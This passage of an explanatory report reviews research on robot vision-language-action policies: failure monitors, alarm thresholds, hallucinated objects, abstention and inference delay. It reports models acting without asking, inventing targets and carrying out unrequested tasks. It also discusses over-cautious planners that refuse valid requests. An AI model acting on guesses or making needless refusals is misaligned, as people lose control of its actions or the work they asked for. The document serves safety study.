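PFD needs no failed runs for training, but Lee and Har used runs with known outcomes to choose how strongly to alter the copies. The best strength was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm. At a strength of 0.3, the ROC-AUC on the real arm was 0.40, worse than guessing, so the simulator's setting of 0.6 would probably have been useless there.

### Plans that keep changing

When π0.5 carries out only 16 of the 50 steps in an action chunk, the 34 unused steps cover the same moments as the first 34 steps of the next chunk. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compare these two sets of predictions. With $H$ steps predicted and $R$ carried out, their score is

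$$\hat s_t=\frac{1}{D(H-R)}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{v_d}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R}\left|a^{\text{old}}_{R+i,d}-a^{\text{new}}_{i,d}\right|,$$

where $D=3$ for the three coordinates of the gripper's position. The term $v_d$ is the distance the gripper is about to cover in direction $d$, so a two-centimetre disagreement counts for more in slow, precise work than in a wide sweep. Because a robot may have a good reason to change its plan once, the monitor uses a running average and reacts mainly to plans that keep changing.

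Seligmann and colleagues combine this with a second check, which measures how far the features in the model's last layer are from those it produced on the training data. Either check can trigger an alarm. Comparing plans works well when the robot's movements become jerky, while the feature check is better at catching a robot that endlessly retries the same movement.

They tested the combination with two policies on six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs per policy and task. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are real at different levels of detection. It ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, where 1 is the maximum.

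The combination misses failures in which the policy ignores the instruction and smoothly carries out a familiar task, because its plans agree and its features look normal. This matters because some VLAs use their instructions only weakly. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn that a robot working around people can't rely on their monitor alone for safety. Comparing plans is also impossible if the robot completes each chunk before predicting the next, as π0.5 did in Lee and Har's tests.

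### Classifiers trained on failures

If developers have recordings of failed runs, they can train a monitor to recognise failure directly. *SAFE* ran several VLAs on many tasks, stored the features from the last layer at each step, and labelled each run as a success or a failure. It then trained a small neural network to compute a failure score from these features. This can work across tasks because a failing policy's features tend to fall in the same region, whether it has dropped a pot or missed a bowl.

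On simulated tasks that the classifier had not seen, its average ROC-AUC was 0.78. The best of the other methods tested reached 0.74.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make such classifiers more reliable in changed conditions. They added runs with extra objects or reworded instructions to both the classifier's training data and the data used to choose the alarm threshold. On a real arm run by π0, this raised F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected, from 0.41 to 0.54. But so many of the runs failed that a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.73. With π0-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a monitor that always raised an alarm. The classifiers' scores are averages over nine thresholds, so a single well-chosen threshold might do better.

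The *SAFE* classifier is trained to treat every step of a failed run as an example of failure, including the steps after the cup has fallen. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, VLA-TuG, that was trained without those later steps so that it would learn what precedes a failure. This requires knowing when each failure happened, which a Gemini model worked out from the videos for about one cent per failed run.

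They then measured the share of failures that each monitor flagged before or as they happened, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. In simulation, VLA-TuG scored 39% and a *SAFE* classifier 30% on types of movement absent from the monitors' training. Both scored 40% on new tasks with familiar types of movement. On unseen tasks with a real arm, VLA-TuG scored 26% and *SAFE* 25%. A monitor whose alarms were equally common in successful and failing runs would score at most 20%, so neither gave much early warning on the real arm.

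### A second model as observer

The monitors described so far use signals from inside the policy or from the robot's movements. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a separate vision-language model with 8 billion parameters that uses images of the scene instead. The model checks the robot's plan against the instruction before the arm moves. After each subtask, it compares images from before and after to judge whether the subtask succeeded.

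To get enough failures, Pacaud and colleagues altered successful recordings. For real robots, they changed the written instruction so it no longer matched the movement, or replaced the final image with the first so nothing seemed to have happened. In simulation, they could also make the gripper miss. This produced more than 36,000 examples, about 31,000 of them for training.

On three sets of real-robot images outside its training data, Guardian judged 70% to 89% of cases correctly, depending on the set and whether it was checking a plan or a movement. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 with no special training on robot failures, scored only 0 to 6 percentage points lower.

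Pacaud and colleagues also let Guardian trigger up to three retries on a real arm. In ordinary conditions, the arm completed 44 of 60 runs with Guardian and 34 without it. When a person moved or swapped objects during the run, it completed 38 of 60 with Guardian and 9 without it. A version of the observer without failure training also helped in the disturbed runs, but it cut successes in ordinary conditions from 34 to 28, so a poor monitor can make a robot perform worse than it would with no monitor.

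### Data, cost and fair comparison

The monitors differ widely in what they need. The times below come from different computers and are only roughly comparable.

| Monitor | Data needed | Added computing time |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Scope (Zhu and colleagues) | Familiar and altered scenes; successful and failed runs | About 2 ms at the start, then under 1 ms per check |
| PFD (Lee and Har) | Successful runs to set the threshold; some runs with known outcomes for tuning | One extra pass through the model for each altered copy |
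| VLA-FAIL (Seligmann and colleagues) | The policy's own training data; runs to set the threshold | 1–2% of the time the policy takes |
| Classifier in *SAFE* | Successful and failed runs on many tasks | Under 0.1 ms per check |
| VLA-TuG (Podolinsky and colleagues) | Successful and failed runs, with the time of each failure | 0.12 ms per check |
| Guardian (Pacaud and colleagues) | About 31,000 labelled training examples | 0.7 seconds per check, or 4.3 if the model writes out its reasoning |

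The best monitor is hard to identify because each team used different policies, tasks and measures, and the same monitor can do well in one test and badly in another. Seligmann and colleagues tested STAC, an older method that compares successive plans by sampling many movements. On LIBERO-Plus, its average area under the precision–recall curve was 1.00 with one policy, X-VLA, and 0.45 with another, π0.5. Part of that gap may reflect how often each policy failed, since this measure tends to rise with the share of failing runs. ActProbe, a monitor that reads the robot's movements and instruction, scored 0.76 after 30 actions in Zhu and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.77 for VLA-Scope, but was among the weakest in Podolinsky and colleagues' tests. Developers therefore need to test a monitor with their own policy, and probably again whenever they update it.

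### Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor also needs a threshold. Conformal prediction sets one from past examples so that the error rate has a stated bound, if new cases resemble the old. For a robot, the usual procedure is:

1. Collect $n$ successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Record the highest warning score in each run.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, $\alpha$.
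4. Sort the $n$ scores and set the threshold at the $k$-th smallest, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 runs and a target of 5%, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

If the robot makes one more successful run under the same conditions, that run's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. This holds for any score, however crude, and whatever the distribution of the scores.

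The method needs at least 19 successful runs for a 5% target. Lee and Har had 20 on their real arm, so their threshold was the highest of the 20 scores, and one odd run could have shifted it a long way. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successes in each real-robot experiment, too few for a 5% target.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of runs that someone might have collected, so a particular set can give a threshold that is too low. Podolinsky and colleagues tested this procedure on familiar simulated tasks and measured a false-alarm rate at or below the target in only 57% to 71% of their 14 repeats. Small test sets add some random variation to such counts.

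A bigger limitation is that the bound covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it perfectly. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore used a stricter method, Learn-then-Test, which looks for thresholds that satisfy two conditions together:

$$P\big(\text{false-alarm rate}\le\alpha\ \text{ and }\ \text{early-detection rate}\ge\beta\big)\ \ge\ 0.9 .$$

If the method can't find a usable threshold, it gives none, so the developer at least learns of the problem before the robot goes into use. The bounds it could certify were modest. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, it found no usable threshold in any of the 14 repeats. With a limit of 20%, it could certify early detection of at least 35% of failures in 7 of the 14.

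### Why the guarantee fails in new conditions

The ranking argument assumes the new run is like the 99 old ones. In an unfamiliar kitchen, even successful runs may differ from the old ones and get higher scores. If a fifth of successful runs now exceed the old 95th score, the false-alarm rate is 20%, although the stated bound is still 5%. Distribution shift therefore makes both the policy and the monitor's threshold less reliable, when people need the monitor most.

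Podolinsky and colleagues measured this effect by setting thresholds on familiar tasks with the standard procedure, then testing them on unseen tasks. The average false-alarm rate was 37% when the target was 20%, and 57% when the target was 30%.

They report that their method's bounds held on unseen tasks in up to 86% of repeats, compared with at most 21% for the baselines. The 86% is 6 of the 7 repeats in which the method gave a threshold, and it covers only the bound on false alarms. The bound on early detection held in 57% to 90% of the repeats with a threshold, depending on the target. The baselines always gave a threshold, so their results include the harder cases that the new method declined. The 21% is the standard procedure's best result at targets of 15% or more, and another baseline, with a threshold that varies over time, reached 29%. These percentages are rough because several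 repeats shared the same unseen tasks.

The advantage is probably real, but it comes partly from cautious thresholds. With a 15% limit on false alarms, the method's thresholds gave only 5% on familiar tasks, so the rate could rise on unseen tasks without exceeding the limit, but they also caught fewer failures. No method can guarantee a particular error rate under every possible shift. Adding altered scenes to the threshold data, as Rajaprakash and colleagues did, makes those data more like the conditions the robot will meet, but the guarantee still does not hold when the robot meets other conditions.

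### When failures are rare, most alarms are false

Even a monitor that keeps its promised error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a household robot fails in 2% of its runs, and the monitor detects 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. In 10,000 runs, the result would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Run would fail | 180 | 20 |
| Run would succeed | 490 | 9,310 |

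Of the 670 alarms, 180 are real, or about 27%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of runs fail,

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{detection rate}}{\pi\cdot\text{detection rate}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-alarm rate}} .$$

A robot that did 100 tasks a day would raise about five false alarms and two real ones, and people may start to ignore the alarms. Catching every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 29%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 79%.

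Published tests make alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in a home where the robot rarely fails, because researchers need many failures to test a monitor. In Podolinsky and colleagues' largest simulated test, 58% of runs failed. With false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs and early detection of at least 35% of failures, they could guarantee that at least 71% of alarms would be real. If only 2% of runs failed, the same two bounds would guarantee just 3%.

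Whether a 27% share is acceptable depends on how disruptive each alarm is. Two or three unnecessary alarms for each useful one may be acceptable if the robot only pauses for a second before it picks up a knife, but may not be if each alarm calls a person to the robot.

### Is the alarm early enough?

Monitors become more accurate later in a run, when there is less left to prevent. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.83 a quarter of the way through a run to 0.98 at the end. For the failures that PFD detected, its alarms came on average 56% of the way through the run. Lee and Har did not record when each failure happened, so this average does not show how many alarms came in time.

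On unseen tasks, with the false-alarm limit at 20%, Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor flagged 37% of failures in time. With the limit at 50%, it flagged 78% in time but also raised alarms in 59% of successful runs. An alarm counted as in time even if it came at the very moment the mistake became apparent, which would be too late if the mistake was hitting a glass.

Computing the score is rarely the main source of delay for monitors that read the policy's internal features. VLA-TuG's score is ready a fraction of a millisecond after the policy produces a chunk of actions, so the robot can block the whole chunk before it starts. But the monitor doesn't produce another score until the next chunk, which comes 0.4 seconds later in Podolinsky and colleagues' main simulation. If someone reaches into the robot's path just after a chunk begins, the monitor gets no image of them until the next chunk.

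Averaging over time adds more delay. In Seligmann and colleagues' comparison of plans, each new disagreement makes up a tenth of the running average. If the plans suddenly begin to disagree by a constant amount, the average takes seven predictions to get halfway to its new level, which is more than two seconds with a new chunk every 0.32 seconds. Their feature check needs no such averaging, which is one reason it tends to give earlier warnings.

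Guardian checks a movement even later, because it needs an image taken after the subtask. It can detect that the cup is on the floor and stop the robot from pouring water where the cup should be, but it can't prevent the cup from falling. It checks the plan before the arm moves, when even a 4.3-second delay may do no harm.

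## What happens when an object is missing or an instruction is unclear?

Suppose someone tells a household robot to put the mug in the dishwasher. If the kitchen has no dishwasher, the robot's vision software may mistake a cupboard door for one. Or the vision software may correctly detect no dishwasher, but the planner may still include the step "open the dishwasher" because the request mentioned one. If there are two mugs on the table, the robot may take one without determining which the person meant.

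People often call both dishwasher errors "hallucination", but they need different remedies. A second sensor may correct a false detection, but it doesn't help when the planner ignores an accurate list of objects. Comparing the plan with the list catches that error, though this check misses a false detection because the nonexistent dishwasher is on the list. Neither remedy helps with the mugs, because the robot has perceived everything correctly and only the person knows what the instruction meant.

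### Cars that brake for nothing

Aside from false objects created by attackers, much of the public evidence on false detections comes from cars with driver assistance, where drivers call the problem phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation into 695,000 Teslas, which had drawn about 25,900 reports. Typically, a car traveling at highway speed with cruise control or a more advanced assistance system on slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many of the complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road.

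A car that loses 15 mph over two seconds ends up about 7 metres behind where it would have been, which matters if someone is following closely. But NHTSA identified no collisions, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without any action by Tesla, citing the low hazard, but said that this did not rule out a defect.

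Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that brakes to avoid a collision, whether or not cruise control is on. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) records that in April 2024 the agency moved its inquiry into false activations in two Honda models to a second stage, called an engineering analysis. NHTSA noted that many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Two other NHTSA files with the same title cover a Volkswagen model and two more Hondas.

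| Cars (model years) | Reports | Crashes that may be related | Stage of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y (2021–2022) | 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V (2017–2022) and Accord (2018–2022) | 1,294 to NHTSA alone | 47 | Engineering analysis opened in April 2024 |
| Volkswagen Atlas (2019) | 187 | 1 | Engineering analysis opened in December 2024 |
| Honda Insight (2019–2022) and Passport (2019–2023) | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis opened in January 2025 |

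It is unclear whether NHTSA had closed any of the three emergency-braking cases by December 2026. The counts are a poor guide to how often each car brakes unnecessarily, partly because publicity affects them. NHTSA noted that Tesla complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and news stories.

These files are also only indirect evidence that the cars detected objects that weren't there. The cars slowed down for no reason the driver could see, but a real car in the next lane or a misread speed limit might have the same effect. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This suggests a perception problem, but the agency did not name a cause.

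A manufacturer could reduce false braking by making the car wait for stronger evidence of an obstacle, but the car would then brake late, or not at all, for some real pedestrians. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that in November the US regulator NHTSA proposed to postpone a requirement for better emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency's head said that the technology had progressed less than expected and that the extra time would make it reliable. A road-safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, replied that the delay endangers road users.

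### Planning around an object that is not there

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 language models a task and a written list of the objects in a simulated home, instead of images. The models had to state the goals in a formal notation, such as "book inside carton", which other software would turn into movements. The list was correct by construction, so if an absent object appeared in the goals, the model had put it there.

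The test had 2,574 cases with four kinds of mismatch between task and scene. For tasks from the VirtualHome simulator, the table shows the share of absent objects that four of the models included in their goals. For the synonym cases, it shows the share of old names that they included.

| Mismatch | Example | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task mentions an extra object | "Don't bump into the printer", but there is no printer | 60.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
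| A needed object is missing | Put the books in the carton, but there are no books | 36.6% | 31.1% | 45.5% | 8.3% |
| The scene uses a synonym | The task mentions a bucket and the list a pail | 27.4% | 27.0% | 36.6% | 7.2% |
| Everything needed is missing | Put the book on the shelf, with only a scanner, a table and a floor | 66.5% | 60.9% | 40.1% | 20.1% |

All 12 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The rates also combine serious errors with trivial ones. A plan that includes "do not touch the printer" counts as a hallucination if there is no printer, even though the instruction is harmless. Writing "bucket" for "pail" could cause an error in a program that expects exact names, but the model has identified the right object. The errors in the second and fourth rows are more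 worrying because the robot would try to handle something that does not exist.

The rates were much lower in the second simulator, BEHAVIOR. When everything needed was missing, GPT-4o's rate was 9.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were zero. BEHAVIOR's tasks usually state which object goes where, while VirtualHome's include requests like writing an email, where the model has to work out that it needs a computer and a keyboard. Many household requests also leave the necessary objects unstated, so the VirtualHome rates are probably more relevant.

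Chakraborty and colleagues also told three of the smaller models about their mistakes and asked for a new plan. When all the objects needed were missing, general feedback lowered Llama 3 8B's rate from 66% to 59%, and naming the absent objects lowered it to 25%. But a program that can name the absent objects could reject the plan, which would be more reliable than asking the model to correct it.

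### A shower instead of a washing machine

A program that rejects every plan with an absent object would still let some bad plans through. When one model was told to turn on a washing machine in a scene with only a bathroom and a shower, its goal was to turn on the shower. When the task was to pick up a cat and stroke it, the model wrote that there was no cat and that it could not meet the goal, then set a goal of picking up some clothes. Every object in these plans is in the scene, so neither plan counts as a hallucination in *HEAL*.

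Some substitutions are sensible, such as using a bowl when there is no plate. To tell these apart from bad ones, such as using the shower for laundry, a planner has to identify the purpose of the request, such as getting the laundry clean or having somewhere to put the food. Even when the purpose is clear, the person may prefer to wait for a clean plate, so the robot should at least mention the substitution before making it.

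### Eight reasons not to act

Abstention means declining to act, or asking a question, when an instruction cannot or should not be carried out as given. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) test it with RoboAbstention, which pairs 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions. The right response is always to abstain. The instructions are all benign. Harmful requests, which a robot may be able to carry out, are a separate problem.

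| Category | Example | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | Fetch a rubber duck when there is none | 1,250 |
| Ambiguous object | Move the wooden block when there are several | 420 |
| Too little information | "Move that over there", with nobody pointing | 1,246 |
| Personal preference | Bring my favourite drink | 242 |
| Physically impossible | Put the keyboard in the cup | 50 |
| Missing ability | Check whether the orange smells bad | 1,067 |
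| Contradiction | Hand over the block without touching it | 837 |
| False premise | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 957 |

Yeke and colleagues tested six models that can write a robot's plan from an image. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions, and the worst, Qwen 3.5 27B, on 9.2%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for robots, abstained on 16.5%. Overall, the six models abstained most often when an object was missing (41.3%) and almost never when several objects fitted the description (2.6%).

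One model, GPT 5.4, failed in several ways. Most often, in 964 cases, it picked one of several possible targets without asking. In 702 cases it treated an uncertain object as if the image had confirmed it, and in 430 it made up a target. In 188 it improvised a test to make up for a missing sense, such as squeezing an object to judge a property the robot has no sensor for.

More reasoning did not help GPT 5.4, which abstained less often at higher reasoning settings, perhaps because it had more opportunity to devise a workaround. Similarly, in *HEAL*, Gemini 2.5 Flash planned around absent objects in 62% of the fully contradictory VirtualHome cases with reasoning on and 47% with it off. Reasoning did improve its handling of synonyms, so the effect depends on the type of mismatch.

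Much of the problem came from the planner's standing instructions. On 1,000 of the tasks, Gemini Robotics-ER abstained 18.2% of the time by default. When Yeke and colleagues added a policy that presented abstaining as a valid response, the rate rose to 90.8%, and adding examples from each category raised it to 93.6%. GPT 5.4 Mini's rate rose from 15.4% to 88.6%. Such large increases from a change of wording suggest that the models could already detect most of these defects but produced plans by default. Developers can therefore improve planners easily, at least those built on general language models.

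However, the test contains no instructions that the robot should carry out, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The 93.6% may therefore reflect a good deal of indiscriminate caution. The test also treats every guess alike, even though taking the nearest block is usually fine when someone wants a wooden block moved and the blocks are interchangeable. Some of the labels may be wrong, since a language model described the photographs from which a program derived the instructions.

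### Robots that move without an instruction

A planner that abstains is only useful if the robot then stays still. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether six trained policies would do so in a simulated kitchen where the robot could do any of ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. Each policy faced the same 200 starting scenes with the same random numbers, and only the instruction changed. A robot counted as staying still if it completed no task, touched nothing and moved its gripper less than 5 centimetres.

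When given an empty instruction, all six policies moved the robot in all 200 scenes. Five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of the scenes. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed a task in only 2.5%, but the first thing its gripper touched was almost always the stove. π0.5 most often put the bowl on the plate, while NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 most often put it on top of the cabinet.

The robots behaved much the same when the instruction was "do something" or a string of meaningless letters. Whether a robot should stay still when told to "do something" is debatable, but it clearly should when the request is impossible. Jang and colleagues gave two versions of GR00T impossible instructions, such as to eat the cream cheese or paint the cabinet red. The robot never stayed still, and it completed some unrelated task in 61% of the scenes with one version and 73% with the other. They tested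 only one version with instructions that named an absent object, and it completed a task in 63.5% of scenes.

These two policies did use the instructions they were given. When Jang and colleagues gave them the instruction for a different task in the same scene, they completed that task 92% and 96% of the time. The words determined which task the robot did but had no influence on whether it did one. OpenVLA-OFT could do some LIBERO tasks without an instruction, probably because it could identify them from the picture. But all ten tasks in the ETRI kitchen share one layout, so the policies had to learn to use the words during training.

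An ordinary benchmark would miss this behaviour because it measures only how often the robot completes the task assigned to each scene. With an empty instruction, ETRI's own version of GR00T completed some task in 63% of 200 scenes, but the assigned task in only 6.5%. The lower figure alone would suggest that the robot does very little.

### Why the policies never learned to wait

In behaviour cloning, every demonstration begins with a task and ends when the person completes it, so every instruction in the training data is paired with movement. Some developers also delete the moments when the robot stood still, because these add little to learning the task. The training data therefore contains no examples in which the correct output is to wait. When the instruction is empty, the policy still has to output a chunk of actions, and it has only learned chunks that are parts of tasks.

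A robot in a home could easily receive such an instruction. Speech recognition may drop the words, the microphone may pick up a sentence from a nearby conversation, or someone may ask for an object that is in another room.

### Three attempted remedies

Jang and colleagues first tried starting every instruction with a sentence telling the robot not to move if it had no task. This never made any of the six policies stay still. Three completed more unrequested tasks than before, and SmolVLA's success rate on real instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. Similar guidance works much better on planners built on general language models, as the RoboAbstention results show. A likely reason is that those models have learned to follow rules in text, whereas the six policies have only learned to associate text with tasks.

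The second remedy was a gate between the policy and the arm. Before the robot moves, the policy predicts one chunk of $k$ actions for the given instruction $\ell$ and another for an empty one, with the same image and random numbers. The gate measures the average distance between the two,

$$d=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\|\frac{a_i(\ell)-a_i(\text{empty})}{\sigma}\right\|,$$

where $\sigma$ scales each dimension of movement by its usual variation. If $d$ is no larger than a threshold $\tau$, the words have made no real difference to the movement, and the arm stays where it is. To set $\tau$, the team repeatedly gave each policy the same instruction with different random numbers, and chose the value that 95% of the resulting differences stayed below.

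For ETRI's version of GR00T, the gate's threshold, $\tau$, was 1.18. The median distance was 0.23 for "do something" and 2.67 for real instructions, so the gate could easily separate them. The gate worked on five of the six policies, where it held the arm still for at least 96% of the empty, vague and meaningless inputs and wrongly blocked 0% to 5% of real instructions.

With π0.5, the gate let through 34% of the meaningless strings and blocked 22% of the real instructions. The blocked instructions were mostly for three tasks, including the one that π0.5 does by default. The gate can't distinguish a real request for the default task from no request, because the robot moves the same way in both cases.

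| Policy | Some task completed, empty instruction | Success on real instructions | Success with the added sentence | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 43.5% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, ETRI's version | 63.0% | 92.5% | 88.0% | 91.5% |
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 73.5% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 75.5% | 1.0% | 67.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% | 95.5% | 82.0% | 95.5% |
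| Evo-1 | 56.5% | 92.0% | 80.0% | 87.5% |

The third remedy addressed the cause by retraining GR00T. Jang and colleagues replaced 15% of the instructions in the training demonstrations with empty, vague or random ones, and made holding still the correct output for those. They did this three times with different random seeds. In 1,800 runs with such instructions, the retrained policies never completed a task and hardly ever touched anything. They still succeeded on 91.5% to 95% of real instructions.

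But the arm did not reliably stay in place, because the policies output tiny movements that added up over 300 steps. In many runs, the gripper drifted more than 5 centimetres. One of the three policies held still in 87.5% to 100% of runs, depending on the input, and another in only 1% to 57%. A slow drift without contact is much less hazardous than doing a task nobody requested, and a simple program could probably suppress it.

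More seriously, retraining did not change how the three policies responded to instructions that named an absent object. They always moved, and they completed some task in 66% to 70% of scenes. They had learned to recognize text that isn't an instruction, but that doesn't help when a normal-looking instruction names something that isn't there. To handle such cases, training would need examples of ordinary requests that do not fit the scene.

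Blocking all movement until an instruction arrives is simpler than any of these remedies and catches every empty instruction. It is worth having, especially if a person types or confirms each command, but it doesn't protect against background speech or impossible requests.

All these results come from simulation, in one kitchen with harmless tasks, but they suggest a danger in robots where a planner sends text to a policy. If the planner outputs "there is no dishwasher" and the software forwards that sentence as a subtask, a policy like these would probably start moving. When the planner abstains, it therefore needs to send a separate signal that stops the arm directly.

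### Asking instead of guessing

When two mugs fit the request, the obvious solution is to ask. An early method for deciding when to do so was KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues published in 2023. It works with a language-model planner:

1. The model turns the request and a description of the scene into a short list of possible next actions. The list also has an option for "none of these".
2. The model answers its own multiple-choice question, which gives a probability for each option.
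3. The robot discards every option whose probability is below a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from the probabilities the model gave to the right answers for past requests. With a target error of 10%, the list includes the right option at least 90% of the time, if new requests resemble the old ones.

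Suppose the threshold is 0.2. For "bring me the mug", the model might give 0.55 to the blue mug, 0.40 to the white one and 0.05 to none of these. Both mugs score above the threshold, so the robot asks which one to bring. For "bring me the blue mug", the blue mug might get 0.95, so the robot fetches it. A nearly even split is a useful warning here because the person cares which mug the robot brings, but not which way it moves around a bottle.

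The guarantee limits how often the robot discards the right reading, but not how often it asks for clarification. A weak model spreads its probability over many options and keeps most of them, so the robot meets its target by asking constantly. The robot also asks only when more than one option remains. If the vision software reports with high confidence a dishwasher that isn't there, and the planner accepts this, "open the dishwasher" will be the only option left and the robot won't ask.

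### What a question costs

Asking takes up the person's time, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the wrong action would be. If $p$ is the probability that the robot's best guess is right, and the person's answer would settle the matter, the robot should ask when

$$(1-p)\times\text{cost of the wrong action} > \text{cost of asking}.$$

If asking a question takes 5 seconds and bringing the wrong mug wastes 30, the robot should ask only when its chance of being wrong is above one in six. If it is clearing a desk and might throw out ten hours of someone's work, it should ask unless that chance is below one in 7,200. No current robot's confidence is reliable enough to establish that the chance is that low, so the robot should ask every time before actions like this.

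KnowNo's basic form uses a single threshold for all requests, and RoboAbstention uses a single abstention rate, so neither reflects this difference. A robot that guessed freely about mugs and never about papers could have the same overall score as one that did the reverse.

If the robot can't see the rubber duck, it can look in the next room before asking a question or guessing. Yeke and colleagues count 287 plans of this kind as failures, because the model planned what to do with the object on the assumption that the robot would find it. Searching is reasonable if the robot is prepared to come back and report that it found no duck.

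There is little evidence on how often cautious robots would refuse or query reasonable requests, though results for the ETRI gate give some indication. Owners may tolerate a gate that wrongly blocks 5% of reasonable requests, but at the 22% measured for π0.5, many would probably switch it off and lose its protection against empty and meaningless instructions. A useful test of abstention would therefore mix defective requests with ordinary ones and report the error rate for each.

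When a mistake would be easy to undo, the robot could also announce its choice as it starts to move, for example by saying "I'll take the blue mug". If the guess is right, the person doesn't have to do anything. But this works only if the robot changes course when the person says "no, the white one", and the ETRI tests gave each policy a single instruction at the start of the run. They show that a policy can follow a different instruction from the beginning, but not that it will respond to a correction once the arm is moving.

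## What happens when decisions arrive late?

Even a correct decision can be dangerous if the scene has changed by the time the robot acts on it. Inference delay is the time from when a controller receives an observation to when the resulting movement is ready. An arm moving at 0.5 metres a second travels 10 centimetres during a delay of 200 milliseconds. If the arm and someone's hand are moving straight towards each other, and the hand is moving at 1 metre a second, the gap closes by 30 centimetres during the same delay.

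Engineers usually count the delay in control steps, the regular intervals at which the motors get new targets. If the delay lasts $\delta$ and a step lasts $\Delta t$, the delay in whole steps is

$$d=\left\lfloor \frac{\delta}{\Delta t}\right\rfloor .$$

At 50 steps a second, each step lasts 20 ms, so a 200 ms delay covers ten steps.

### From the camera to the motors

Large models often run on a separate computer. The robot shrinks its camera images and sends them over a network. The model computes an action chunk, which is sent back to the robot, and the robot passes the chunk's targets to its motor controllers. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, timed these stages for π0.5 on two robots, using a cable connection to a computer in the same building.

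| Stage | Fixed robot | Wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 97 ms | 97 ms |
| Network, both ways | 7 ms | 21 ms |
| Resizing the images | 1 ms | 11 ms |
| Other | 3 ms | 10 ms |
| Total | 109 ms | 139 ms |

Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FutureRTC*, measured a delay of about 170 ms on another two-armed robot. The model took 99 ms, the local network 40 ms, and processing and saving data 30 ms. The camera and the motors add further delay.

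Distant servers can take longer. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimates for π0 that range from 3 ms on a data-centre chip with no network to 273 ms on a slow cloud server reached over 4G. These estimates assume very efficient software. The estimate for one graphics card is 31 ms, but Black, Galliker and Levine measured 76 ms for π0.5 on the same card.

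### Waiting or carrying on

The simplest way to handle the delay is to wait. The robot carries out part of a chunk, stops, takes a new picture and stays still until the next chunk arrives. Its joints are then still where they were when the picture was taken. But waiting slows the robot down, and the demonstrations contain no such pauses, so the stop-and-go motion is itself a distribution shift.

The alternative is asynchronous control, in which the robot keeps executing the old chunk while the model computes the next one. When the new chunk arrives, its first $d$ actions are out of date, so the robot skips them. The two chunks may not fit together. If the old one goes over an obstacle and the new one goes under it, switching between them requires a violent jerk, and averaging them may send the arm into the obstacle. When Black, Galliker and Levine averaged overlapping chunks with an extra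 100 ms of delay, the arms shook so badly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

### Real-Time Chunking

The same team's solution, Real-Time Chunking, makes each new chunk continue the old one:

1. While the robot is still moving, it sends a new observation. The software assumes that the delay, $d$, will be as long as the longest of the last ten.
2. The robot will carry out the next $d$ actions of the old chunk before the reply arrives, so the software treats them as fixed.
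3. The model generates a new chunk that starts with those actions and fills in the rest, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture.
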